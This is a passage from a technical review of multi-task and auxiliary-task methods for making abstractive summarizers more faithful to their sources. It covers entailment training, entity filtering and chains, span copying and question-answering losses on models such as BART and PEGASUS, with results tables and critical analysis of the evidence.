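The gains on CNN/DailyMail were below 0.3 points, and adding question generation to entailment brought essentially no further gain. The gains also depended on how the tasks shared weights. Hard sharing gave a ROUGE-1 of 39.51 and soft sharing of the outer layers and attention gave 39.32. Both scores are below that of the summarizer with no auxiliary task, so the same tasks and data could produce slight negative transfer.

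The number of named entities in the summary that never occur in the source is better evidence of faithfulness than ROUGE. The model trained with entailment generation alone produced 17.2% fewer of them than the baseline. An entailment classifier gave its sentences an average probability of 0.912 of following from the article, up from 0.907 for the baseline. The entity count is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on a classifier's predictions, though it has the same limits as source precision. Question generation improved salience very slightly, raising the share of the reference's important words that also appeared in the summary from 27.75% to 28.06%.

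Crowd workers compared the model trained on both tasks with the baseline on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. They preferred it for relevance 43 times and the baseline 22 times, with 35 ties. But the instructions defined relevance as a mixture of importance, correctness and lack of repetition, so the result doesn't show that the model's summaries were more faithful.

In an independent evaluation, *SummEval* (2020), three experts rated summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 5 for consistency with the source. Guo and colleagues' model scored 4.90, and the pointer-generator, the 2017 summarizer on which they had built their baseline, scored 4.65. BART scored 4.94. Copying the article's first three sentences scored 4.98, so a summarizer can earn a high rating by copying. Copying probably doesn't explain the lead of Guo and colleagues' model over the pointer-generator, because 2.84% of its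 two-word sequences were absent from the source, against 2.24% of the pointer-generator's.

It is less clear that entailment was responsible. Another summarizer in *SummEval* scored 4.95 without any entailment data. It was trained with a second decoder that had no attention and could not copy, which forced the encoder to store more of the important information.

### Did the summary improve, or only the classifier?

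Entailment can also be a classification task. *Ensure the Correctness of the Summary* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) trained an LSTM on Gigaword and shared its whole encoder with an entailment classifier. The encoder turns two sentences into vectors u and v. The classifier takes both vectors, their absolute difference and their element-by-element product, and predicts whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Training alternated between 100 batches of summarization and 10 of classification.

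A classifier on the encoder can't directly train the decoder, so Li and colleagues changed the decoder's training too. They sampled altered versions of each reference and trained the decoder to write them. The sampling favoured versions that stayed close to the original and that an entailment scorer rated as following from the source. (A later section covers entailment scores used as rewards.) They also tried both changes on a stronger summarizer with selective encoding, a filter on the encoded source that uses no entailment data. A dash in the table means they reported no figure.

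| Model | ROUGE-1 | Summaries judged correct | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic summarizer | 43.76 | 60.6% | 0.46 |
| With shared encoder | 45.11 | – | – |
| With entailment-weighted decoder training | 44.71 | – | – |
| With both | 45.36 | – | 0.63 |
| Selective encoding | 45.58 | 69.4% | 0.57 |
| Selective encoding with both | 46.28 | 74.2% | 0.71 |

Five postgraduates judged whether each of 500 summaries contained wrong information. Selective encoding alone accounted for 8.8 of the 13.6 percentage points between the basic and the final model. The two entailment methods together added the other 4.8 points, or 24 summaries in 500. That is about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of judgements are independent, so it could be due to chance. Nobody judged the shared encoder on its own, so its effect on correctness is unknown.

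The entailment scores look better but are weaker evidence. Li and colleagues describe only one scorer, the one that guided the decoder's training, and a decoder can learn to get higher scores from a particular scorer without making fewer errors. Their combined model also used fewer words from outside the source than the basic summarizer, so some of the improvement may come from more copying.

Their results show that the classifier's accuracy is not a reliable measure of summary quality. They varied the number of classification batches per 100 summarization batches from 5 to 100. Classification accuracy rose with that number, but it exceeded the accuracy of a classifier trained alone only at the higher settings. For the summarizer they chose 10, near the bottom of the range. Entailment training raised the summaries' ROUGE scores even where joint training did not improve the classifier.

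Even perfect accuracy on entailment would not be enough to produce a good summary. In one example, the source sentence is about a New York taxi driver who never thought of keeping the diamond rings a passenger had left in his trunk. The basic model wrote that he "denies keeping" them, which distorts the story. The model with both entailment methods wrote only that diamond rings had been found in a suitcase, which follows from the source but leaves out the driver and what he did.

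### Mixed results with pre-trained models

Guo and Li's summarizers had to learn language from their training pairs, so almost any extra text might have helped. Guo and colleagues tested this by giving the summarizer word vectors trained on the auxiliary datasets, but full multi-task training still did better. A pre-trained model starts with far more knowledge than word vectors can provide, so an auxiliary task has less to add.

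Magooda, Elaraby and Litman (2021), in *Exploring Multitask Learning for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization*, looked at very small datasets, where help should matter most. Their main one held student comments on university lectures, with between 209 and 286 training examples depending on which course they held back for testing. They used two models: a pre-trained BERT encoder with a new LSTM decoder, and T5, a fully pre-trained encoder-decoder whose earlier training had included CNN/DailyMail summaries. The auxiliary tasks were:

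- paraphrase detection, deciding whether two texts express the same ideas;
- extractive summarization, deciding whether a sentence belongs in the summary;
- concept detection, marking the keywords;
- language modelling, filling in masked words (BERT only).

| Training | BERT ROUGE-1 | BERT ROUGE-L | T5 ROUGE-1 | T5 ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization only | 26.82 | 21.50 | 36.08 | 31.57 |
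| With paraphrase detection | 27.83 | 23.05 | 36.75 | 32.30 |
| With extractive summarization | 28.51 | 21.41 | 29.99 | 24.80 |
| With concept detection | 27.11 | 21.10 | 35.46 | 30.81 |
| With language modelling | 27.22 | 21.31 | – | – |

Paraphrase detection was the only single task to raise every ROUGE score on both models. It also raised T5's ROUGE-1 on product and business reviews from 34.0 to 34.1 with 58 training examples. Language modelling raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 on the student comments but lowered ROUGE-L in four of the five combinations that included it. Extractive summarization, which seems the most similar to the main task, raised BERT's ROUGE-1 by 1.7 points but lowered T5's by 6.1.

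In another test, with 1,500 news articles, no combination improved all three ROUGE scores. The single-task model's ROUGE-1 was only 13.3 there, so the summaries were too poor for small differences in score to mean much.

Magooda and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and there is reason to doubt that paraphrase detection improves it. Besides an ordinary paraphrase dataset, they used documents paired with their human summaries as examples of paraphrase. If a summary adds a detail that isn't in the document, the encoder learns that the two can still have the same meaning. Entailment would rule out the addition, because it requires the summary to follow from the document.

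Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison of auxiliary tasks on BART in *Analyzing Multi-Task Learning for Abstractive Text Summarization*. They added a training stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, using 18 datasets in six families: classification, commonsense reasoning, entailment, reading comprehension, advanced reading comprehension and summarization. They then fine-tuned BART-Large on Reddit posts and on scientific articles from arXiv. They also compared three training schedules: drawing each batch from a single dataset, mixing all datasets within a batch, and introducing datasets one by one while returning to earlier ones.

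Their main measure was METEOR, which, like ROUGE, compares the summary with the reference. The ranges below cover the three schedules.

| Extra training | Reddit | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| None, baseline in the main results | 0.087 | 0.281 |
| None, full numerical precision | 0.231 | 0.306 |
| Entailment | 0.030–0.082 | 0.111–0.182 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.230–0.235 | 0.282–0.284 |
| Summarization | 0.231–0.235 | 0.282–0.288 |
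| All six families | 0.037–0.228 | 0.008–0.281 |
| Best combination tested | 0.236 | 0.290 |

Nearly all of the gain from reading comprehension on BART's Reddit summaries disappears when the baseline is run in full precision. The main experiments used half precision, which stores numbers with fewer digits to save time and memory, and there the baseline scored 0.087. An appendix reports that BART in full precision, with no extra training, scores 0.231. On arXiv, this plain BART beats every combination.

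The Reddit scores also fall into two groups, one around 0.23 and the other below 0.09, with almost nothing between. Three of the low-scoring runs used different tasks or schedules but got identical results to three decimal places on all six measures. That looks more like failed training than a graded effect of one task on another. Kirstein and colleagues conclude that the choice of task family matters more than the schedule, but their results don't establish this. Training on all six families scored 0.228 on Reddit with mixed batches and 0.037 with one task at a time. The results also provide no evidence about faithfulness, since every measure compares the summary with the reference.

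Another approach keeps most task-specific learning out of the shared weights. *Boosting Few-shot Abstractive Summarization with Auxiliary Tasks* (2021) gives BART an adapter for each task, a small trainable module inside the pre-trained network. It recasts every task as reading comprehension to give them the same format, and adjusts how much each auxiliary task counts during training. The method improved summaries in specialist fields with little data. *Meta-Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization* (Chen and Shuai, 2021) also draws on other datasets. It achieved the best results of the time on six small datasets while training only 0.7% as many weights as earlier work. Training fewer weights limits how far a small dataset can pull the model from its pre-trained state. Both methods target a shortage of data rather than unsupported statements.

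### Newer tests of task mixtures

*MedHal* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to detect false medical statements, using examples built from summarization, question answering or information extraction. Each source raised the detector's F1 score by at least 5 points, and summarization helped most. Although summarization data improved the classifier, it doesn't follow that training the classifier would make the same model write more faithful summaries.

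Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, show that this inference can be misleading. They generated eight types of task from 110 papers on motor control and ran 751 fine-tuning experiments on Qwen3 and Mistral models. In each run, they trained a model on 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen tasks, and tested it on a task left out of training. On the largest Qwen3 model, replacing an average task with writing definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, by 5.3 percentage points. Adding multi-hop questions to the mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. An earlier study of over a hundred tasks, which Kirstein and colleagues cite, found that training on summarization generally made models worse at most other kinds of task.

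The choice of tasks mattered much more than the number. Training the same Qwen3 model on all seven other tasks raised multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%, while dropping three of them, including critiques of research methods, raised it to 34%. The pattern of helpful and harmful tasks was similar in Qwen3 and Mistral (correlation 0.88), whereas Magooda and colleagues, who used BERT with an untrained decoder and T5, found that extractive summarization helped one model and harmed the other. One possible reason is that their two models differ far more in prior training than two modern language models do. The pattern was less consistent on a second collection of papers, so a summarizer for court records may need a different mixture of tasks from one for news.

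None of the eight tasks was summarization. For open questions, Siboni and Rostami counted an answer as correct if its sentence vectors were close enough to those of the reference answer. An answer with one wrong name could still pass this test.

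## Predicting which names belong in the summary

Name prediction needs no separate dataset, because the labels come from the summarization data. A named-entity recognizer, a program that finds names in text, lists the names in the reference summary and checks whether each one appears in the article. If it does, the name is labeled as belonging in the summary; otherwise, as with "Norfolk" in the bridge example, it gets no label.

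Nan and colleagues trained BART's encoder to mark the names that belong in the summary, and also tried having the decoder list names before writing the summary. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, trained PEGASUS to write such a list, then deleted unsupported names from it. Xiao and Carenini let PEGASUS copy whole names from the article, with an optional score for each name's relevance.

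### Filtering the references by name

In all these studies, part of the improvement comes from cleaner training data. The researchers removed references containing names that don't appear in the article, but their rules differ so much that their datasets have little in common. On XSum, Nan and colleagues keep about two thirds of the training pairs, and Xiao and Carenini keep about a fifth. Narayan and colleagues, who count dates and numbers as well as names, keep 31%.

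The gap is even wider on CNN/DailyMail. Nan and colleagues delete only the reference sentences that contain an unmatched name, so they keep 286,791 of 287,112 pairs. Xiao and Carenini discard every pair whose reference contains an unmatched name, which leaves 105,847.

The choice of test articles matters as much. Nan and colleagues also filtered their test set, so that no model could score higher for including an unsupported name that appeared in the reference. This excluded a third of the XSum test articles, so their figure of 98.2% source precision after filtering does not cover them.

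Narayan and colleagues measured what share of the names, dates and numbers in PEGASUS's summaries came from the source article. The share was 80.0% when the article contained all of those in the reference summary, and 36.1% when it didn't. Training on filtered references raised these figures to 88.7% and 50.1%, so about half of the items in the second group were still unsupported. For an article about the footballer Luke Leahy, PEGASUS wrote "Paddy Leahy" when trained on all the references and "Declan Leahy" when trained on the filtered ones.

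### Marking names on the encoder

The classifier that Nan and colleagues put on BART's encoder gives each article token one of three labels: the beginning of a name that belongs in the summary, the inside of such a name, or outside. In "Westmere Bridge closed on Monday", "Westmere" is a beginning, "Bridge" is inside, and the other words are outside. One extra layer turns each encoder vector into probabilities for the three labels. With z_t as the correct label for token t of the document D, the auxiliary loss is

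$$L_{\text{aux}}=-\sum_t \log p(z_t\mid D)$$

Besides source precision, Nan and colleagues compare the names in each summary with those in the reference. Precision is the share of the summary's names that the reference also has, and recall is the share of the reference's names that the summary has. These are their XSum results in percent, averaged over five training runs:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Source precision | Precision against reference | Recall against reference |
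|---|---|---|---|---|
| All references | 45.6 | 93.6 | 73.3 | 80.3 |
| Filtered references | 45.4 | 98.2 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| Filtered, with classifier | 45.3 | 98.2 | 78.0 | 79.8 |
| Filtered, names written first | 43.4 | 99.0 | 77.1 | 80.0 |

All of the gain in source precision came from filtering, not the classifier, on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and a third news dataset, Newsroom. The classifier did slightly improve the choice among names that the article contains. On XSum, it raised precision against the reference by 0.7 points, where the standard deviation between runs was about 0.3. Nan and colleagues only tried the classifier on filtered references, so its effect on the original ones is unknown.

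A model can also raise its source precision by naming fewer things. For one article, the unfiltered BART wrote about "Wales midfielder Becky Lawrence", a name that doesn't occur in the source. The filtered model avoided the problem by writing in the first person: "It's been a great few weeks for me as a player-manager". That is a poor summary for a news reader, but it doesn't lower source precision. The recall column suggests that this was uncommon, since the filtered models included nearly as many of the reference's names as the unfiltered ones.

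### Writing the names before the summary

In their other design, Nan and colleagues change only BART's training target, which becomes a list of the names that belong in the summary, then a separator, then the summary. The list is a fed-back prediction because the decoder attends to it while writing the summary.

This needs no extra layer and no separate loss weight. If C is the list and S the summary, the ordinary loss on the longer target splits into two parts:

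$$-\log p(C,S\mid D)=-\log p(C\mid D)-\log p(S\mid C,D)$$

The part for the list is in effect an auxiliary loss with a fixed weight of 1.

On XSum, writing the names first gave the highest source precision in Nan and colleagues' table but lowered BART's ROUGE-1 score by two points. They suggest that the longer output makes decoding harder. Narayan and colleagues found almost no such drop with PEGASUS. Their list, which they call an entity chain, includes dates and numbers and follows the order of the summary. They also extended pre-training by a million steps, in which the model wrote an entity chain followed by the sentences removed from a document.

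The table gives their results on the full test sets. The name scores combine precision and recall against the reference.

| Model | XSum ROUGE-1 | XSum names | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-1 | CNN/DailyMail names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 47.56 | 53.48 | 44.05 | 49.93 |
| Chain in fine-tuning only | 47.44 | 54.62 | 44.85 | 53.17 |
| Chain in pre-training and fine-tuning | 47.80 | 55.49 | 45.11 | 53.22 |

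The name scores improved on both datasets, but they measure agreement with the reference, and an XSum reference often names things that the article doesn't. The chains slightly lowered precision measured against the source. On the XSum articles that contain everything their references name, source precision was 80.0% for plain PEGASUS, 77.0% with chains in fine-tuning, and 75.1% with chains in pre-training as well. Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that planning alone does not ensure faithfulness, because a model that learns from unfaithful references will plan unfaithful summaries. On the bridge article, for example, it could learn to put "Norfolk" in the chain.

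Once a name is in the chain, the decoder nearly always uses it, even if the name is not in the article. When Narayan and colleagues gave their model the correct chain, taken from the reference summary, its summaries scored 98.6 on names. The score was no lower on articles that lack some of the reference's names.

### Deleting unsupported names from the chain

When the decoder follows the chain, editing the chain is also a convenient way to change the summary. After the model generates a chain, Narayan and colleagues delete every name, date or number (or part of a name) that doesn't occur in the article. The decoder then writes the summary from the shortened chain.

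An article is "full" if it contains every item in its reference summary's chain and "partial" if it lacks at least one. For 50 articles of each kind, the researchers measured source precision and had three people rate the faithfulness of each summary from 1 to 5.

| Training and model | Source precision, full | Rating, full | Source precision, partial | Rating, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All references: PEGASUS | 80.0% | 4.20 | 36.1% | 3.15 |
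| All references: chain | 75.1% | 4.13 | 35.7% | 3.31 |
| All references: edited chain | 94.3% | 4.09 | 74.6% | 3.53 |
| Filtered: PEGASUS | 88.7% | 4.39 | 50.1% | 3.37 |
| Filtered: chain | 80.6% | 4.19 | 49.1% | 3.55 |
| Filtered: edited chain | 94.3% | 4.41 | 82.6% | 3.85 |

Deletion raised source precision on partial articles from 35.7% to 74.6% for the model trained on all references. Precision didn't reach 100% because nothing forces the decoder to keep to the chain.

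On full articles, deletion raised the source precision of the model trained on all references by 19 points, but its human rating fell slightly, from 4.13 to 4.09. No rating differences on full articles were statistically significant. On partial articles, filtering and deletion together were rated higher than most alternatives, but not significantly higher than filtering with the chain unchanged. Deletion without filtering wasn't significantly better than leaving the chain unchanged either. The human ratings therefore don't establish that deletion by itself makes summaries more faithful, though 50 articles is a small sample for detecting a modest improvement.

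The Leahy article shows that after an unsupported item is deleted, the model can add another doubtful claim. The model trained on all the references wrote the chain "Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two" and summarized the story as Walsall signing Liam Leahy from Falkirk on a two-year deal. The article contains neither "Liam" nor "two", so the editing step removed both. The new summary had Walsall signing "Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer". This removed the wrong first name, but the decoder still ended the sentence with the terms of the deal, as football reports usually do, and the shortened chain required terms without a number. From the same chain, the model trained on filtered data wrote "for an undisclosed fee". The article can't support both versions. Neither phrase is a name, date or number, so neither affects source precision.

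Deletion can also remove true details that the article does not support. According to the reference, for example, Leahy did sign for two years. On partial articles, the editing step cut ROUGE-1 from 49.0 to 44.9, largely because the references contain the names it removes. Anyone choosing a model by ROUGE would therefore reject the edited chains on the articles where they raise source precision most.

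*Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025) tested several kinds of plan with small language models on stories and, contrary to earlier work, reports no considerable gain in quality or faithfulness. Plans written by Claude, a much larger model, improved quality but only partly reduced unfaithfulness.

*Using Multimodal and Language-Agnostic Sentence Embeddings for Abstractive Summarization* (2026) extracts names from a French document with a recognizer instead of predicting which ones belong in the summary. It drops names recognized with less than 90% confidence and gives the rest to the decoder of BARThez, a French model based on BART, as its opening tokens. This list can contain only names from the document, but it doesn't indicate which ones matter.

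### Copying whole names

Xiao and Carenini leave the target summary almost unchanged and alter how PEGASUS produces a name. An ordinary decoder writes "Barack Obama" token by token, and can go wrong halfway through. Their mechanism, SpanCopy, can insert the whole name in a single step:

1. A recognizer finds the names in the article. The vector for name j, written e_j, is the average of the encoder's vectors for its tokens.
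2. At step i, the decoder's state h_i gives each name a copy score, the dot product of a query computed from h_i and a key computed from e_j.
3. A gate, also computed from h_i, gives a number q_i between 0 and 1 for how strongly to favour copying.
4. The model multiplies the copy scores by q_i and the ordinary scores for vocabulary tokens by 1 − q_i. One softmax over both sets turns them into probabilities.

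With o for the raw scores, the last step is

$$p_i=\mathrm{softmax}\big([(1-q_i)\,o_i^{\text{vocabulary}},\;q_i\,o_i^{\text{copy}}]\big)$$

During training, a name that occurs in both the article and the reference summary becomes a single item to copy. The loss is otherwise unchanged, so copying alone is a change to the decoder rather than an auxiliary task.

The auxiliary task is an optional component called Global Relevance. A small classifier reads each name's vector and estimates the probability r_j that the name belongs in the summary. Its gold label is 1 if the reference contains the name and 0 otherwise. The model then multiplies each copy score by r_j as well as by the gate. The training loss is

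$$L=(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{sum}}+\beta\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

Dividing by 1 − β gives the familiar form with λ = β/(1 − β). *Official code for Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization* sets β to 0.6 for XSum and 0.9 for its filtered version, making λ 1.5 and 9. Nan and colleagues used at most 0.5. The two losses add up different numbers of terms, so the weights aren't strictly comparable, but relevance clearly gets a large weight here. Xiao and Carenini chose β on subsets of 2,000 training and 200 validation examples, so chance could have strongly affected their choice.

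They tested on the two news datasets and on scientific papers from PubMed and arXiv. In the filtered versions, every name in the reference occurs in the article. The figures are source precision in percent:

| Dataset | PEGASUS | With copying | With copying and relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 89.92 | 91.89 | 91.31 |
| XSum | 41.23 | 41.89 | 42.79 |
| PubMed | 67.03 | 68.91 | 66.91 |
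| arXiv | 52.70 | 56.88 | 54.21 |
| CNN/DailyMail, filtered | 92.85 | 94.64 | 95.02 |
| XSum, filtered | 77.32 | 84.30 | 83.75 |
| PubMed, filtered | 73.59 | 73.74 | 74.15 |
| arXiv, filtered | 68.13 | 72.12 | 67.56 |

Copying gained an average of about 2.2 points over PEGASUS on the four original datasets. Adding the relevance score cut the average gain to about 1.1 points and left the model just below plain PEGASUS on PubMed. Xiao and Carenini report averages of 2.13 and 0.72 instead, partly because their arXiv row repeats the differences from the filtered data. But on the news datasets, copying lowered the combined score for agreement with the reference's names, from 42.3 to 41.3 on CNN/DailyMail and from 41.0 to 39.7 on XSum.

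Copying gained only 0.7 points on the original XSum but 7.0 on the filtered version. Many names in the original references don't appear in the article, so the model can't copy them. Training pushes it to write them from its vocabulary instead, which teaches it to invent names even though the copy mechanism was meant to keep them faithful.

### When the relevance score overrides the decoder

Relevance is hard to predict when few names qualify. In the filtered arXiv data, an average paper contains about 162 names, and only about 2 of them belong in the summary. A classifier that rejected every name would be right nearly 99% of the time. With the relevance score, the model reached 67.56% on this dataset, below plain PEGASUS at 68.13%. Xiao and Carenini also point out that the papers far exceed the model's limit of 1,024 tokens, so it processes only the opening part of most of them.

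They print the relevance scores for one CNN article, about Americans stranded by the fighting in Yemen. "The State Department" scores 0.23 and "U.S." scores 0.15, although only "U.S." is in the reference. Suppose that at some step the decoder favours the right name, with invented copy scores of 6 for "U.S." and 5 for "the State Department".

| Name | Copy score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
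| U.S. | 6 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| The State Department | 5 | 0.23 | 1.15 |

"U.S." is more likely than "the State Department" until the multiplication reverses their order. The gate can't restore the order, because it multiplies both scores by the same number. The decoder's scores depend on the article and the summary so far, whereas the relevance estimate is the same at every step, so here a fixed estimate for the whole document overrides the decoder's ranking for this particular sentence.

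Xiao and Carenini describe the relevance score as a prior distribution over the names. An ordinary prior would multiply the probabilities, but the relevance score multiplies the raw scores that go into the softmax. Multiplying the probabilities would give "U.S." a weight of e⁶ × 0.15, about 61, and "the State Department" e⁵ × 0.23, about 34, so the decoder would still choose "U.S." Multiplying raw scores can also make an unlikely name more probable, because a low relevance estimate moves a negative copy score closer to zero.

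Small relevance estimates also weaken copying as a whole. Suppose the gate is 0.8 and an ordinary vocabulary word has a raw score of 5. Without relevance, the two names score 4.8 and 4.0, and the word scores 1.0. With relevance, the names fall to 0.72 and 0.92, so the word scores highest. Vocabulary words need not appear in the source, so the next name could again be invented. A relevance score could therefore lower source precision, although training can compensate by learning larger copy scores, and nobody has tested how often this happens.

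Xiao and Carenini explain the disappointing results on the original data differently. They suggest that relevance ties the model too closely to names in the source and discourages new names that belong in the summary. This could explain worse agreement with the references, but not why source precision was lower than with copying alone on three of the four datasets.

In the actual Yemen summaries, plain PEGASUS introduced Ivan Watson, a CNN correspondent who isn't in the article and whose name probably came from the model's training data. Copying alone gave a short summary with the right names, saying that Americans are trapped in Yemen and that the U.S. considers it too dangerous to evacuate them. With relevance added, the summary named the U.S. and then repeated the point with the State Department as the speaker. Xiao and Carenini blame the relevance score for bringing in a name of little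 salience. A single example can't show that the order flipped as in the calculation above, but such a flip would produce this result.

### Why a name from the source can be part of a false claim

All of these designs train the model to predict whether a name belongs in the summary, but their labels don't record what the person or organization did. Suppose a reference for the bridge article says that engineers found cracks and that Tidewell will run extra boats. The encoder classifier should mark "Tidewell", the chain should include it, and the relevance score should be high. All three predictions would be correct even if the decoder then wrote that Tidewell found the cracks.

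An entity chain can even encourage such an error. To show how users could steer a summary, Narayan and colleagues took an article about Lord Browne, the former head of BP, and gave the decoder the chain "Brent Crude, Unions". The decoder had to include both names, and it attributed a warning about oil prices to "the former chief executive of the Unions". Deleting names that don't appear in the article would not prevent this kind of mistake. Restricting a decoder to names from the article might even turn some extrinsic errors into intrinsic ones, if the decoder replaces an invented name with one from the article that doesn't fit.

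Source precision can still miss errors when it counts dates as well as names. In an example from the survey by Li and colleagues, the source says that the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. A summary that dates the approval to 2014 scores 100% on source precision because all its names and dates appear in the source. *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (2026) makes the same criticism of measures that compare names.

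Errors involving names are common. Shen, Liang and Xuan (2023), in *Mitigating Intrinsic Named Entity-Related Hallucinations of Abstractive Text Summarization*, describe an article in which the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights put the deaths in Syria's war at 310,000, while the U.N. estimated at least 220,000. The summary attributed the higher figure to the U.N. They checked 100 summaries by a small BART model on each dataset and counted 17 intrinsic and 8 extrinsic errors involving names on CNN/DailyMail, and 23 intrinsic and 1 extrinsic on XSum. The single extrinsic error on XSum is hard to reconcile with the low source precision that others find on that dataset. Shen and colleagues count wrong places, times and numbers separately, which may explain some of the difference.

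Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. *HALoGEN* (2025) sorted about 100 unfaithful statements from summaries by large language models into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. Only 17 were extrinsic, and 11 of those came from one small model, OLMo 7B Instruct. Wrong names and wrong predicates (what the summary says someone did) were common among the intrinsic errors.

Shen and colleagues built an auxiliary task around the link between a name and its context. For each name, a program collects the sentences in the article that mention or refer to it. The task trains BART's encoder to represent the name as closer to one of those sentences than to a sentence about some other name. A companion task does the same for names and the pronouns that stand for them. Both are supervision-only, and their labels come from the article, so an unfaithful reference can't corrupt them. The table gives the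 errors in 100 summaries:

| Type of error | CNN/DailyMail, BART | CNN/DailyMail, with both tasks | XSum, BART | XSum, with both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, intrinsic | 17 | 7 | 23 | 12 |
| Names, extrinsic | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 11 | 17 | 56 | 42 |
| Total | 36 | 31 | 80 | 55 |

Intrinsic name errors fell by more than half on CNN/DailyMail and by almost half on XSum. But other errors rose on CNN/DailyMail, including wrong numbers, which went from 1 to 5. Training on the sentence task alone produced fewer errors in total on CNN/DailyMail (24) but more on XSum (71). With only 100 summaries per dataset, the fall in intrinsic name errors is better supported than any ranking of the two versions.

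## Answering questions about the document while summarizing it

Unlike a name label, a question can test whether a model knows who did what. In the bridge article, the right answer to "Who found cracks in the bridge's supports?" is "engineers", and a model that confuses the roles might answer "Tidewell". Training a summarizer to answer such questions might therefore reduce the intrinsic errors that name labels miss.

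Li and colleagues list three ways to use question answering: as a second training task, as a reward, or to rank finished summaries. Two early studies used it as a reward for extractive summarizers. *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018) and *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (2019) took sentences from a human-written summary, blanked out a word in each, and rewarded the summarizer for selecting text that helped to fill the blanks. Extractive summarizers only copy text, so they mainly learned from the questions what to include.

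Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization*, added question answering as a second task for BART and PEGASUS. In their Faithfulness Enhanced Summarization model (FES), this task is meant to prevent intrinsic errors by improving the model's understanding of the article. A separate margin loss is meant to prevent extrinsic errors, which they attribute to a decoder that relies too much on which words usually follow others.

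### Where the questions come from

FES gets its questions from the software behind *QuestEval*, the question-answering measure introduced earlier:

1. The software takes the named entities and nouns in the article as possible answers.
2. A fine-tuned T5 model writes a question for each answer.
3. A question-answering model tries each question, and the software keeps only those it answers correctly.

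This leaves an average of 38 question-answer pairs for a CNN/DailyMail article and 27 for an XSum article. FES uses eight of them. For training, Chen and colleagues choose the eight pairs whose answers overlap most with the reference summary, measured by ROUGE-L, and call them oracle pairs. A new article has no reference summary, so a separate model based on BART predicts which pairs matter.

Every answer comes from the article, so no question can have "Norfolk" as its answer. An unfaithful reference can influence which facts the questions cover, but it can't add false information.

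FES also receives the selected questions, without their answers, when it summarizes a new article, so the task does more than supervise training. A poor choice of questions can affect the summary even if FES answers them all correctly. FES is also trained on oracle pairs but tested on predicted ones. Chen and colleagues accept this mismatch because of results in *GSum* (2020), which describes a summarizer that takes extra guidance, such as key sentences, as input. With predicted guidance at test time, that summarizer scored 43.78 on ROUGE-1 after training on oracle guidance and 41.61 after training on predicted guidance.

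### Finding the answers in a graph

The encoder turns the article and the questions into token vectors. FES averages these into one vector for each question, sentence and entity, and makes each vector a node in a graph. Two-way links connect sentences to questions and to entities, so information from a question reaches an entity through the sentences.

Each node then updates its vector with a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors. If h̃ᵢ is the old vector of node i, Nᵢ is its set of neighbours and the W's are trained weights, the update is

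$$z_{ij}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W_a[W_b\tilde h_i;W_c\tilde h_j]\big),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\sum_{l\in N_i}\exp(z_{il})}$$

$$h_i=\tilde h_i+\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in N_i}\alpha_{ij}W_d\tilde h_j\Big)$$

LeakyReLU and σ are simple nonlinear functions. The score z_ij measures how relevant neighbour j is to node i, and a softmax turns the scores into the weights α_ij. FES repeats the update several times.

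The answer selector combines the entity vectors with the question vectors through another attention step, and a small network outputs the probability that entity j answers question i. With â as the correct labels, n_q questions and n_e entities, training maximizes

$$L_c=\sum_{i=1}^{n_q}\sum_{j=1}^{n_e}P(\hat a^i_j)$$

Chen and colleagues call this a loss, but training minimizes the total, so this term would need a minus sign. They sort the questions and entities alphabetically so that the model can't learn answers from their positions. FES gives exactly the right answer to 77.8% of questions, compared with 76.3% without joint training.

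### Matching the summary's attention to the questions

The decoder attends to the entity vectors before it attends to the article's tokens. An alignment loss encourages it to look at the entities that answer the questions. Let Aⁱ be the answer selector's distribution over entities for question i, and E_t the decoder's attention over entities at step t. The loss is

$$L_{KL}=D_{KL}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n_q}A^i\;\Big\|\;\sum_{t=1}^{n_y}E_t\Big)$$

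where n_y is the length of the reference summary. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, and FES applies it in both directions. Only some of the decoder's attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) have this loss, so the others remain free to follow the needs of the summary.

Summing the distributions loses track of which answer belongs to which question. Suppose the bridge article has two questions, who found the cracks and which company will run extra boats. The summed answers put equal weight on "engineers" and "Tidewell". A decoder that attends to "Tidewell" while writing about the cracks, and to "engineers" while writing about the boats, produces the same total, so L_KL does not penalize the swap. The alignment loss has the same weakness as name labels, and the decoder can get who did what only from the encoder's vectors.

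### A margin over a model without the article

For the margin loss, Chen and colleagues fine-tune a second copy of BART or PEGASUS as a language model, which predicts each summary word from the preceding ones and has no access to the article. The margin for a reference word is the summarizer's probability for it minus the language model's:

$$m_t=P(y_t\mid y_{<t},X)-P^{LM}(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

X is the article. A large margin means that the article helped. Writing P_t for the first probability, the loss is

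$$L_m=\sum_{t=1}^{n_y}(1-P_t)\,\frac{1-m_t^5}{2}$$

The factor 1 − P_t reduces the loss for words that the summarizer already predicts well. This matters for words like "of", whose margin is near zero because both models predict them easily.

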